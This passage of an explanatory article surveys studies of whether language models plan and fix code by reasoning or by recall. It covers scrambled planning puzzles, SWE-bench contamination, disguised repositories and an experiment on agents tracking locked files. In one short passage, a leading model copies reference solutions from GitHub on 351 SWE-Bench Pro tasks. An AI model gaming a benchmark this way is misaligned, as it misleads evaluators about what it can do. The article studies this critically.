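A valid plan doesn't always require much foresight. In the Blocksworld traces, Gemini often describes a well-known method, which is to move every block to the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works if the model correctly tracks which block is on which. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well in domains with repetitive actions, such as Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and then tightens nuts at a gate. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while the best planner solved 38.

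Sokoban is closer to the problem of changing a live database, because some moves can't be undone. An agent pushes boxes around a grid and can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 tasks with ordinary names and 14 with random strings, while the best planner solved 22. Gemini could avoid irreversible mistakes in about a third of the tasks with either set of names.

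### Recognising a problem by its structure

Replacing the words in a planning problem with random strings leaves its structure intact, so a model may still recognise the problem. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from a grid in which one thing pushes another.

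| Domain | Recognised when scrambled | Solved with ordinary names (of 45) | Solved with random strings (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | No | 36 | 35 |
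| Rovers (vehicles explore a planet) | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

When the names were replaced with random strings, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group of domains, falling from 104 to 97 in those it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If its success depended on recognising the domain and recalling how to solve it, scrambling should have hurt much more in the unrecognised domains. The equal losses are therefore good evidence that it wasn't simply translating the scrambled tasks back into familiar ones.

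The evidence is limited, however. Google's public interface shows only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, so the model might have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it. The counts are also noisy, because each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, probably by chance. The loss of one task in Miconic could be the net result of several losses and gains. The check also covers only one model, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more tasks.

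The model might also have matched the problems to familiar ones by their abstract structure, without naming the domain. A lift carrying passengers between floors is much like a truck carrying packages between cities, and one of the worked examples in the prompt came from a domain of the second kind, called Logistics. No renaming test can rule this out. But recognising the structure gives the model only a method, which it still has to apply to a new arrangement of objects, and VAL rejects the plan if even one action is impossible.

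Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly in a test of the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They turned it into a problem about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table became a root, each tower became a branch, and the four actions detached points and attached them elsewhere. This removes the associations with blocks and towers, though "detach" and "attach" still hint at what the actions do.

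With ordinary names, Gemini 3 Pro solved tasks that required collecting more than 100 goal blocks, each from its own tower. On the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. Its successful plans used about 47 reasoning tokens per step regardless of length, as one would expect if it worked through the moves one by one.

The researchers think it did, but they concede in a footnote that they can't rule out a repeated pattern. One of their results suggests such a pattern. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing the towers independently no longer gave the shortest plan, the model solved about as many tasks as before, but its plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. It seems to have fallen back on a cruder routine that still worked. The claim that its successful plans were otherwise optimal also needs some caution, since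 the paper reports a success rate of about 58% in the simpler series, with 21% of tasks solved optimally.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also test a model beyond familiar examples by keeping the ordinary names and making a well-known puzzle larger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested models that write reasoning traces, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Most of the argument that followed was about two of the puzzles.

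In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. This happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which take 255 moves to solve, but at only three pairs in River Crossing, which take 11. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began writing shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

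Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, made several objections:

- Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so the Apple team had marked models down for failing to do what nobody could.
- The Tower of Hanoi answers were very long, and models sometimes stopped early on purpose. One wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
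- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version. They pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a 64,000-token answer has room for the full solution with 12 or 13 disks, and the models failed on puzzles well below that size. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move partway through it.

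The program is hard to interpret. It shows that the models could produce the method, and a working agent could run it. But the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model that only retrieves would also write it well.

Experiments by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple suggest that the models failed more at carrying out moves than at planning them. When the team put the solution method into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about jumping checkers, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Sinha and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they gave models a complete plan for adding numbers. Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 in the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with 10. This is to be expected if each move carries a similar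 small risk of error, because the first error can come early however many moves remain.

The difference in results between the puzzles is better evidence for matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. But Lawsen argues that each Tower of Hanoi move is trivial to choose, which could explain the long correct runs just as well.

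*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached, so the length of the answer was no longer a possible cause of failure. The model still failed at around eight disks. The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns, and these began to struggle at four disks. In most trials, the copies made no illegal moves but moved the disks back and forth without making progress. The copies could check the precondition of each move without having a plan that reached the goal.

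On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take almost 200 crossings, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and fetch the others one pair at a time, so the same two crossings repeat until everyone is across. In the smaller puzzles, few sequences are safe and the model has to find one. A short plan may therefore require the model to look ahead more than a long plan that it can easily produce by repetition.

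Later models have succeeded at plan lengths well beyond those at which the Apple team's models failed. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift domain. This rules out a general collapse after a few hundred moves, though it doesn't show how GPT-5 chose the steps.

### Rules that nobody writes down

In all these tests, the model receives written rules that state which actions exist and what each one requires and changes. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* divides planning into discovering this information and putting the right actions in order. The tests measure only the second part.

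A planning version of the online shop would list "a current backup exists" as a precondition of changing the schema. A competent model would make the backup first because the plan would otherwise be invalid, just as it takes *b* off *c* before picking up *c*. A real server doesn't list this precondition, so the agent has to supply it from its own knowledge of databases, which may well be tied to the familiar names that the tests remove. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 scrambled tasks show that it can order actions by their stated consequences, but not that it would think of unstated ones.

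The planning tests are harder than an agent's usual work because the model must write the whole plan before seeing any result. But they are also easier, because the task file describes the starting state completely, every action does exactly what the rules specify, and nothing changes unless the plan changes it. Other researchers have renamed the contents of code repositories, where many of the rules are unwritten, and some have tested agents on tasks whose state is hidden or changes while the agent works.

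## Coding tests in which a known repository is renamed and rearranged

A coding agent isn't given a list of rules for how the software works, so it usually has to read the code to find out, unless the model has already learned about the project in training. Most tests of coding agents use well-known public projects, so researchers have begun disguising those projects to see how much an agent's success depends on recognising them.

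### How SWE-bench works

The best-known of these tests, SWE-bench, has 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task begins with an issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature in a repository (a project's files and their history). The project's developers have since fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives only the issue's text and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent edits the code, which must then pass every test in two sets that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail before the fix and pass after it. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else.

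In the second set, predicting the side effects of an edit helps an agent avoid them, but the agent can also pass by trial and error.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a smaller version of SWE-bench that software engineers had checked by hand. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, removed those with unclear issues or unfair tests, and ended up with 500. This version became the standard measure of coding agents, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. All 500 tasks come from twelve Python repositories. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the tasks as mostly simple bugs in well-known projects.

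The issues and the developers' fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. A model could therefore pass a task by remembering the fix. It could also remember only the project's layout, go straight to the right file and work out the fix there, or it could work out everything from the code in front of it. All three approaches get the same grade. Using knowledge of the layout is fair, since an experienced developer on the project would have it too, but it won't help an agent with a company's private code.

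### Signs that models remember the tasks

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of an issue, without the repository or a list of its files, and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 76%, achieved by OpenAI's o3 according to Prathifkumar (2025). Song (2026) reports in *Cross-Context Verification* that the best result on files from outside the benchmark was 53%.

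A model can often guess the file without remembering it, because issues may mention parts of the code by name and many projects have similar layouts. This is probably how models did so well outside the benchmark. The 23-point gap is better evidence of familiarity, although the outside projects may have had less predictable layouts. A model that knows which file to open may still have to work out the fix.

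OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because many of the tests were faulty. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't named in the issue, so an agent that fixes the bug correctly but gives the function another name will fail.

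OpenAI's other reason was contamination, and the two problems make each other worse. An agent can't work out from the issue that it must use the name `get_annotation`, but it can know this if it remembers the original code. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web toolkit Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

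OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes. Claude quoted a comment from the code verbatim, and Gemini produced a fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had been given the developers' fix and might have revealed part of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The published cases are examples and don't show what share of the tasks each model has memorized.

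A model that can reproduce a fix from memory on request may still work it out from scratch during a normal run. In a very small experiment, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine of the problems five times each, and it wrote identical patches (sets of code changes) for two Django problems without seeing the repository. Both fixes are only about two lines long, so the match is weaker evidence than a match on a long patch would be.

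### A repository in disguise

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the repository itself. Their software, SchrodingerRepo, applies four kinds of change that make a project look unfamiliar without affecting what it does, much as other researchers scrambled the names in planning puzzles.

| Change | What the agent sees | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
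| Rewording | The same issue in different words and a different order | A second model looked for missing information, then an engineer reviewed the text |
| Renaming | New names for the project's folders, files, classes and functions | Software recorded each substitution so that it could reverse it exactly |
| Reordering | Functions and classes in a different order within a file | The project's tests confirmed that everything else still worked and the bug was still there |
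| Rewriting | Different code with the same behaviour near the bug | The same tests |

The software splits each name into parts and replaces each part. `QuerySet`, Django's name for a collection of database results, might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can then become `Ledger` in other names. Names that belong to Python or outside libraries stay the same. The real files also keep their names, because a translator sits between the agent and the computer. When the agent opens a file under its new name, the translator opens the real file and replaces the names in its text before the agent sees it.

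Human reviewers also checked 100 random examples of each change and confirmed that the task and the necessary information were unchanged. After each run, the software converted the agent's edits back to the original repository, where the standard tests graded them.

Chen and colleagues ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code, with a limit of 250 actions per task. They made three disguised versions of every task and averaged the results. Three of the models attempted all 500 tasks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 with the strongest signs of leakage into training data.

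| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Reworded only | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Renamed only | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Reordered only | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Rewritten only | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
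| Average actions, original | 20 | 11 | 46 | 51 |
| Average actions, all four changes | 33 | 20 | 100 | 92 |

All four changes together lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming alone lowered it as much as all four did for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and nearly as much for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4-mini, renaming accounted for a little over half of the loss. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying much on its exact wording.

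The comparison between renaming and the other changes isn't quite fair, however. Renaming covered the whole repository, but to save computing time the researchers reordered and rewrote only the files or passages that the developers' fix changed, so an agent searching the rest of the project still found the code in its usual order. Reordering and rewriting everything might have hurt performance more.

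Renaming and rearranging the repositories also made the runs longer. Exploration (navigating folders, searching, reading files and running small pieces of code to see what they do) made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The rest were editing and testing. Familiarity with the original repositories had apparently spared the agents a lot of searching.

Three-quarters of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions were reading and searching, and fewer than 4% were small trial runs of code. Such runs made up 31% of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's extra actions, so it often checked what the code did before changing it. Chen and colleagues think DeepSeek kept more of its score because it explored more. That may be right, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite took even more actions on the original tasks and lost the most. Gemini's tasks were also the most leaked, so it is hard to say how much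 its exploration helped.

### One bug in two versions of Django

The researchers describe one task, django-11999, in detail. It concerns a method that Django creates automatically. Suppose a shop stores each order's status as a single letter, such as S for "Shipped". Django creates a method, `get_status_display()`, that returns the full word. A programmer who wants different wording can write a method with the same name, but in the version with the bug, Django replaces the programmer's method with its own. The fix is to create the automatic method only if the programmer hasn't written one.

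In the original repository, the agent listed the files and then searched `django/db/models/` for methods with names of this kind, which led it to two files. In the first, it found the line that installed the automatic method without checking for an existing one. After a brief look at the second, it identified what to change. The run took 37 actions.

In the disguised version, the same code had these names (`%s` stands for the name of a field, such as "status"):

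| Original name | Disguised name |
|---|---|
| `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` |
| `django/db/models/base.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` |
| `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

This time the agent listed all the Python files, looked through the top-level folders and searched the source code and the tests before it opened the right file. After it found the code that creates the method, it still read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration files, and set up a small program to reproduce the bug. The run took 217 actions and ended with the same patch.

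The agent therefore didn't need the original names to solve this task. The names saved it most of the work of finding the code and, apparently, of checking its understanding, since it skipped checks in the familiar version that it ran in the unfamiliar one. Skipping them is efficient when the code hasn't changed since the model's training, but an agent that does so would be more likely to miss a change.

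The agent may instead have produced the matching patch by recognising Django under its new names and remembering the fix, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban from its structure in a scrambled puzzle. Chen and colleagues write that the agent was confirming that the new names corresponded to the original behaviour, which fits this explanation. The run was also an extreme case, since even DeepSeek-v4-Flash's average rose only from 46 actions to 100.

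### Lost memories or misleading names

Chen and colleagues conclude that good scores on SWE-bench depend partly on familiar features of the repositories. But renaming can also make code harder to understand. Even a reader who has never heard of Django can infer from `QuerySet` that the code deals with a set of query results, while `LedgerSuite` suggests something to do with accounts. A skilled programmer new to the project would also work more slowly and make more mistakes with the second name. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from poorer understanding of the code, rather than from the agent no longer recognizing the repository.

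Unlike a scrambled planning puzzle, a disguised repository comes with no explanation of the new names. Only the code fully specifies what a function does, so an agent that can't trust the names has to read much more of it.

To find out whether the disguise makes tasks harder in general, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection that keeps adding new issues. All the tasks dated from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model couldn't have seen their fixes in training. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, and its average number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If misleading names were the main problem, the success rate should have fallen here too, and the number of actions should have risen more.

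This is the best evidence for the recall explanation, but it is weak. The 17.27% success rate represents 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The 19 may also have been the easiest of the new tasks, with bugs that were simple to find under any name. The researchers ran this check with only one model, so it can't explain the other three models' losses.

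Another result points the other way. They renamed and rearranged the code in three repositories outside SWE-bench and asked models 144 questions about it. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and renaming alone lowered it by 4.0 points. The questions didn't ask for bug fixes that the model could have remembered. The score may have fallen because the model knew the original projects from training, but it could equally have fallen because misnamed code is harder to read. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell by only about half a point, though it took 43% more actions.

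A fairer test would replace some names with accurate synonyms and others with misleading ones. Renaming `QuerySet` to `RequestCollection`, for example, would remove the familiar word but keep the description. Any drop in success with accurate synonyms would be much better evidence of recall. It would also help to compare the same model's drop in success on leaked and unleaked tasks, because the largest drop came from the model that attempted only the most leaked tasks, and the difference could be due to the model.

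### Copied code in the strongest models

SchrodingerRepo reports results for three small or inexpensive models and GPT-5.1, an older model. Stronger models might depend less on familiar names because they understand code better, or they might depend on them more because they remember more code. The later studies look for signs of copying in stronger models' output.

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to build whole projects. Each of the 186 tasks came from a real GitHub repository, but the agent received only a written specification and an empty folder, and had no internet access. A task counted as complete only if the project passed every hidden test the researchers had written for it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 67.7% of the tasks.

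To measure copying, the researchers divided the agent's code into every possible run of 12 consecutive tokens. They then calculated the share of these runs that also appeared in the original repository,

|*G*₁₂ ∩ *R*₁₂| / |*G*₁₂|,

where *G*₁₂ is the collection of runs in the generated code and *R*₁₂ is the collection in the original. A share of 100% would mean that every 12-token run in the agent's code also occurs in the original.

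| Model | Tasks completed | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks with more than 50% overlap | Tasks with more than 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

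An overlap of 98% without internet access is hard to explain except by memorization. By this measure, three Claude models each wrote code that was more than half identical to the original on 24 to 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, never did. The newer Claude models thus both complete more tasks and reproduce more of their training data.

Copying made little difference to success, however. On tasks with more than 50% overlap, the success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on other tasks for Claude Fable 5, but 9.6 points higher for Claude Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8. For Opus 5, the difference amounts to two or three tasks out of 25, which could easily be chance. Copying may help little because the tests check the behaviour in the specification, so memorised code can fail if it differs from the specification in some detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also came close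 to the top score with very little overlap, so a model can do well without copying long passages. It may still have used a memorised project design but written different code, which the overlap measure wouldn't detect.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also completed more tasks each time Ding and colleagues raised their reasoning effort, from low to extra high. If the models had mainly been reproducing memorized code, the extra reasoning should have helped much less.

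*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of word-for-word copying in a different kind of work. Its tasks include refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. For successful runs, the researchers compared the lines the agent had added with those in the reference solution. On refactoring tasks, the average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means the two sets of lines are identical. Some similarity is normal because refactoring often consists of moving existing lines. When agents wrote new tests for existing code, the average was only about 0.1. The researchers say that their check doesn't prove the models had memorised nothing. It also didn't include Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5. Opus 4.6, the only model from this check that appears in the table above, showed little copying in that table either.

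### Looking up the answer

Agents can also copy a fix they don't remember by finding it online. This happened in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 larger tasks that OpenAI had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to a later audit by OpenAI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks, about two-thirds, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

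Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and cut off the agents' access to everything except the model. In 119 of the repairs, they changed tasks whose tests required something the instructions didn't mention. These changes remove an advantage that memory gave on SWE-bench Verified, because an agent no longer has to know the original code to find a detail such as a function's required name. Engineers also checked edited instructions by having a colleague who hadn't seen the original task solve it from the new text alone.

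Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, and the weakest of the 11 systems compared solved 87.2%. Online copying and unstated requirements can't explain scores this high. But all the repositories and fixes are older than the models, and the researchers accept that their precautions don't prevent a model from using what it memorised in training. A near-perfect score on public tasks of this kind therefore can't show how much the model worked out for itself.

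### How much of the score comes from familiarity

Renaming and rearranging the repositories in SchrodingerRepo reduced the number of tasks solved by 8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 19% for GPT-5.1, 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and 25% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which was tested on tasks that were especially likely to have leaked. Familiarity may account for less of the models' success than these drops suggest, because the new names also misled the models about what the code did. It may account for more if a model recognized the repository anyway, as the agent in the Django example perhaps did. Either way, the models still solved about three-quarters or more as many tasks as before when most of the familiar names were gone, so remembering a project's names can't explain most of their success.

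For stronger models, the only estimate of how much familiarity helps comes from copied text. Claude Opus 5 had a 9.6-point advantage on high-overlap tasks, which made up 25 of the 186. If memory explains that whole advantage, copying added about 1.3 points to the model's overall score of 67.7%. The same calculation gives 0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Claude Fable 5. These figures leave out remembered designs and shorter passages, so the full effect of familiarity could be larger. Running the strongest models on disguised repositories would give a better estimate, especially if the new names described the code accurately.

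## Tests of whether agents track and predict the effects of actions

A code repository usually stays as the agent left it, so an agent that misunderstands the code can read it again or run the tests. Other systems change while the agent works, and some actions have effects that appear only when it is too late to correct them. In those cases the agent depends more on keeping track of the current state and predicting what its actions will do.

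An agent that takes a harmful action may have been unable to predict the harm, may not have tried to, or may have predicted it and acted anyway. The list of commands is the same in all three cases, but an experimenter can tell them apart by asking the agent for a prediction or by giving it one.

| Failure | In the shop | What an experimenter would see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot predict the effect | It thinks about what the copying script will do and wrongly concludes that no phone numbers will be lost | It gives the wrong answer when asked |
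| The agent does not try to predict | It could have spotted the fault in the script, but runs it without considering the result | It answers correctly when asked, and acts better if it has to answer first |
| The agent predicts but does not use the prediction | It writes that the script may destroy the only copy, then runs the script | It takes the harmful action with the correct prediction in its context |

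The remedy also depends on why the agent fails. An agent that can't predict the effects of its actions needs a better model or a simulator. One that can predict them but doesn't try may only need a harness that prompts it to. If an agent ignores its own predictions, a separate check has to block the action.

### Files whose locks change

An agent needs to know the current state to predict correctly what an action will do. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests whether agents keep track of a state that changes. The environment has three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive folder, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

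At the start, the agent sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. If `beta.log` starts unlocked and the agent reads two announcements about it, the file has been locked and then unlocked again, so the agent may move it. The announcements and commands all stay in the context window, so the agent can always work out which files are locked. It can also use a turn to check a file.

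The researchers counted the agent's attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the original folder, and measured the violation rate,

*V* = attempts on locked files / all such attempts.

The experiments used two models that are small by current standards, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion). Each can write a reasoning trace or answer directly with the same weights, so the researchers could switch reasoning on and off without changing the model.

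Reasoning might help in two ways. Writing it gives the model a chance to work out the state before it acts, and keeping it in the prompt gives the model notes to consult later. The researchers measured the two effects separately:

Δ(generating) = *V*(no reasoning) − *V*(reasoning, earlier reasoning deleted)

Δ(retaining) = *V*(reasoning, earlier reasoning deleted) − *V*(reasoning, earlier reasoning kept)

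For Qwen3-8B, the violation rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. Generating reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining that reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, a difference that could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate similarly fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

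Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in longer runs. In runs with sixteen turns and seven flips, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% when it reasoned afresh each time, and 1.7% when it also kept its earlier reasoning.

Keeping notes from earlier reasoning in the prompt also reduced violations when the model wasn't reasoning afresh. On 400 saved decisions, violations fell from about five per hundred decisions to about one for Qwen3-8B, and from about ten per hundred to one for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this drop came from taking fewer actions. With the notes and no fresh reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B safely moved 24 log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without them.

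### Notes that have gone out of date

To test what happens when a model's note becomes outdated, the researchers found points in saved runs where the model had correctly noted whether a file was locked. They continued each run in two versions. In one, a new announcement said that the file's lock status had changed, which made the note false. In the other, there was no announcement and the note stayed true.

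In 75 cases, the note described the file as unlocked and the announced flip then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when it didn't, although the prompt included the announcement both times. When a note correctly described a file as locked, having the note reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3. The model seems to have followed the note even when it was out of date. An agent that reads notes from an earlier session could make the same mistake.

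The researchers also measured how much the announcement changed the model's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the action always changed to suit the new lock, and 0 means the announcement made no overall difference. With notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11. Fresh reasoning raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.31, still well below 1.

Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, an earlier announcement had already flipped the same file, and the reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. To test whether the model was confusing the new announcement with the old one, the researchers numbered the announcements and told the model that each was a separate event. In a rerun, this reduced the errors from 26 to 13. In these cases the model tried to work out whether the file was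 locked but lost track of how many times it had been flipped.

### Knowing that a file is locked and moving it anyway

Losing count doesn't explain most of the errors that Qwen3-8B made without reasoning, though. It made 112 attempts on locked log files, and 106 of them were on files that the text had explicitly described as locked and that nothing had flipped since. In separate tests on saved histories, the researchers asked the model whether such files were locked, and its answers were almost perfect. (Its answers about files that had flipped an odd number of times were worse than guessing, because it tended to repeat the old value.)

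Giving the model the correct state didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took 400 saved histories for each model and put different text directly before the next command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts that hit a locked file | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts that hit a locked file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
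| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Even with the accurate table, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete 32 locked files. The table led the model to attempt about twice as many moves and didn't reduce the total number of violations. The model had both the information that a file was locked and the rule against touching locked files, but it connected the two only when it generated its own reasoning. Adding dots made no difference, so extra tokens alone weren't enough.

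This is close to the third failure in the first table, except that here the model ignored a known fact rather than a prediction. It also suggests that a harness can't make an agent safe just by inserting an up-to-date description of the state, at least if the agent is a small model that acts without reasoning.

### Reasoning written for another history

A model could write sensible reasoning and then act for some other reason. To test for this, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started locked or unlocked. The model wrote reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning between the two. If the reasoning had no effect on the model's actions, the model would still act according to the history in its prompt.

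Qwen3-8B acted according to the reasoning it was given. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, switching the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

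The researchers also edited only the sentences about the lock in a finished trace. This changed the move in just one pair, so the models apparently followed the trace's conclusion about what to do without rechecking the facts that led to it.

In a harder version, an announced flip changed the file's lock before the decision, so the model had to update the file's state in its reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the outdated value, moving the locked file in 17 of 122 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. After its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved either file after reasoning, and the swap had little effect.

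In these tests, the reasoning trace largely determined the action, and for Qwen3-8B it did so even after the state had changed. This partly addresses the concern that a trace may be a familiar sentence with no effect on the action. However, a wrong trace influenced the action as much as a correct one.

All this evidence comes from two small models by one developer. Reasoning also reduced violations in the other Qwen3 models the researchers tried, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but these are all far smaller than the leading models. A larger model might well keep track of four locks without writing anything down. The environment also kept every event in the prompt, and old notes may matter more when a harness has replaced the events with a summary.

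### Predicting what a program will do

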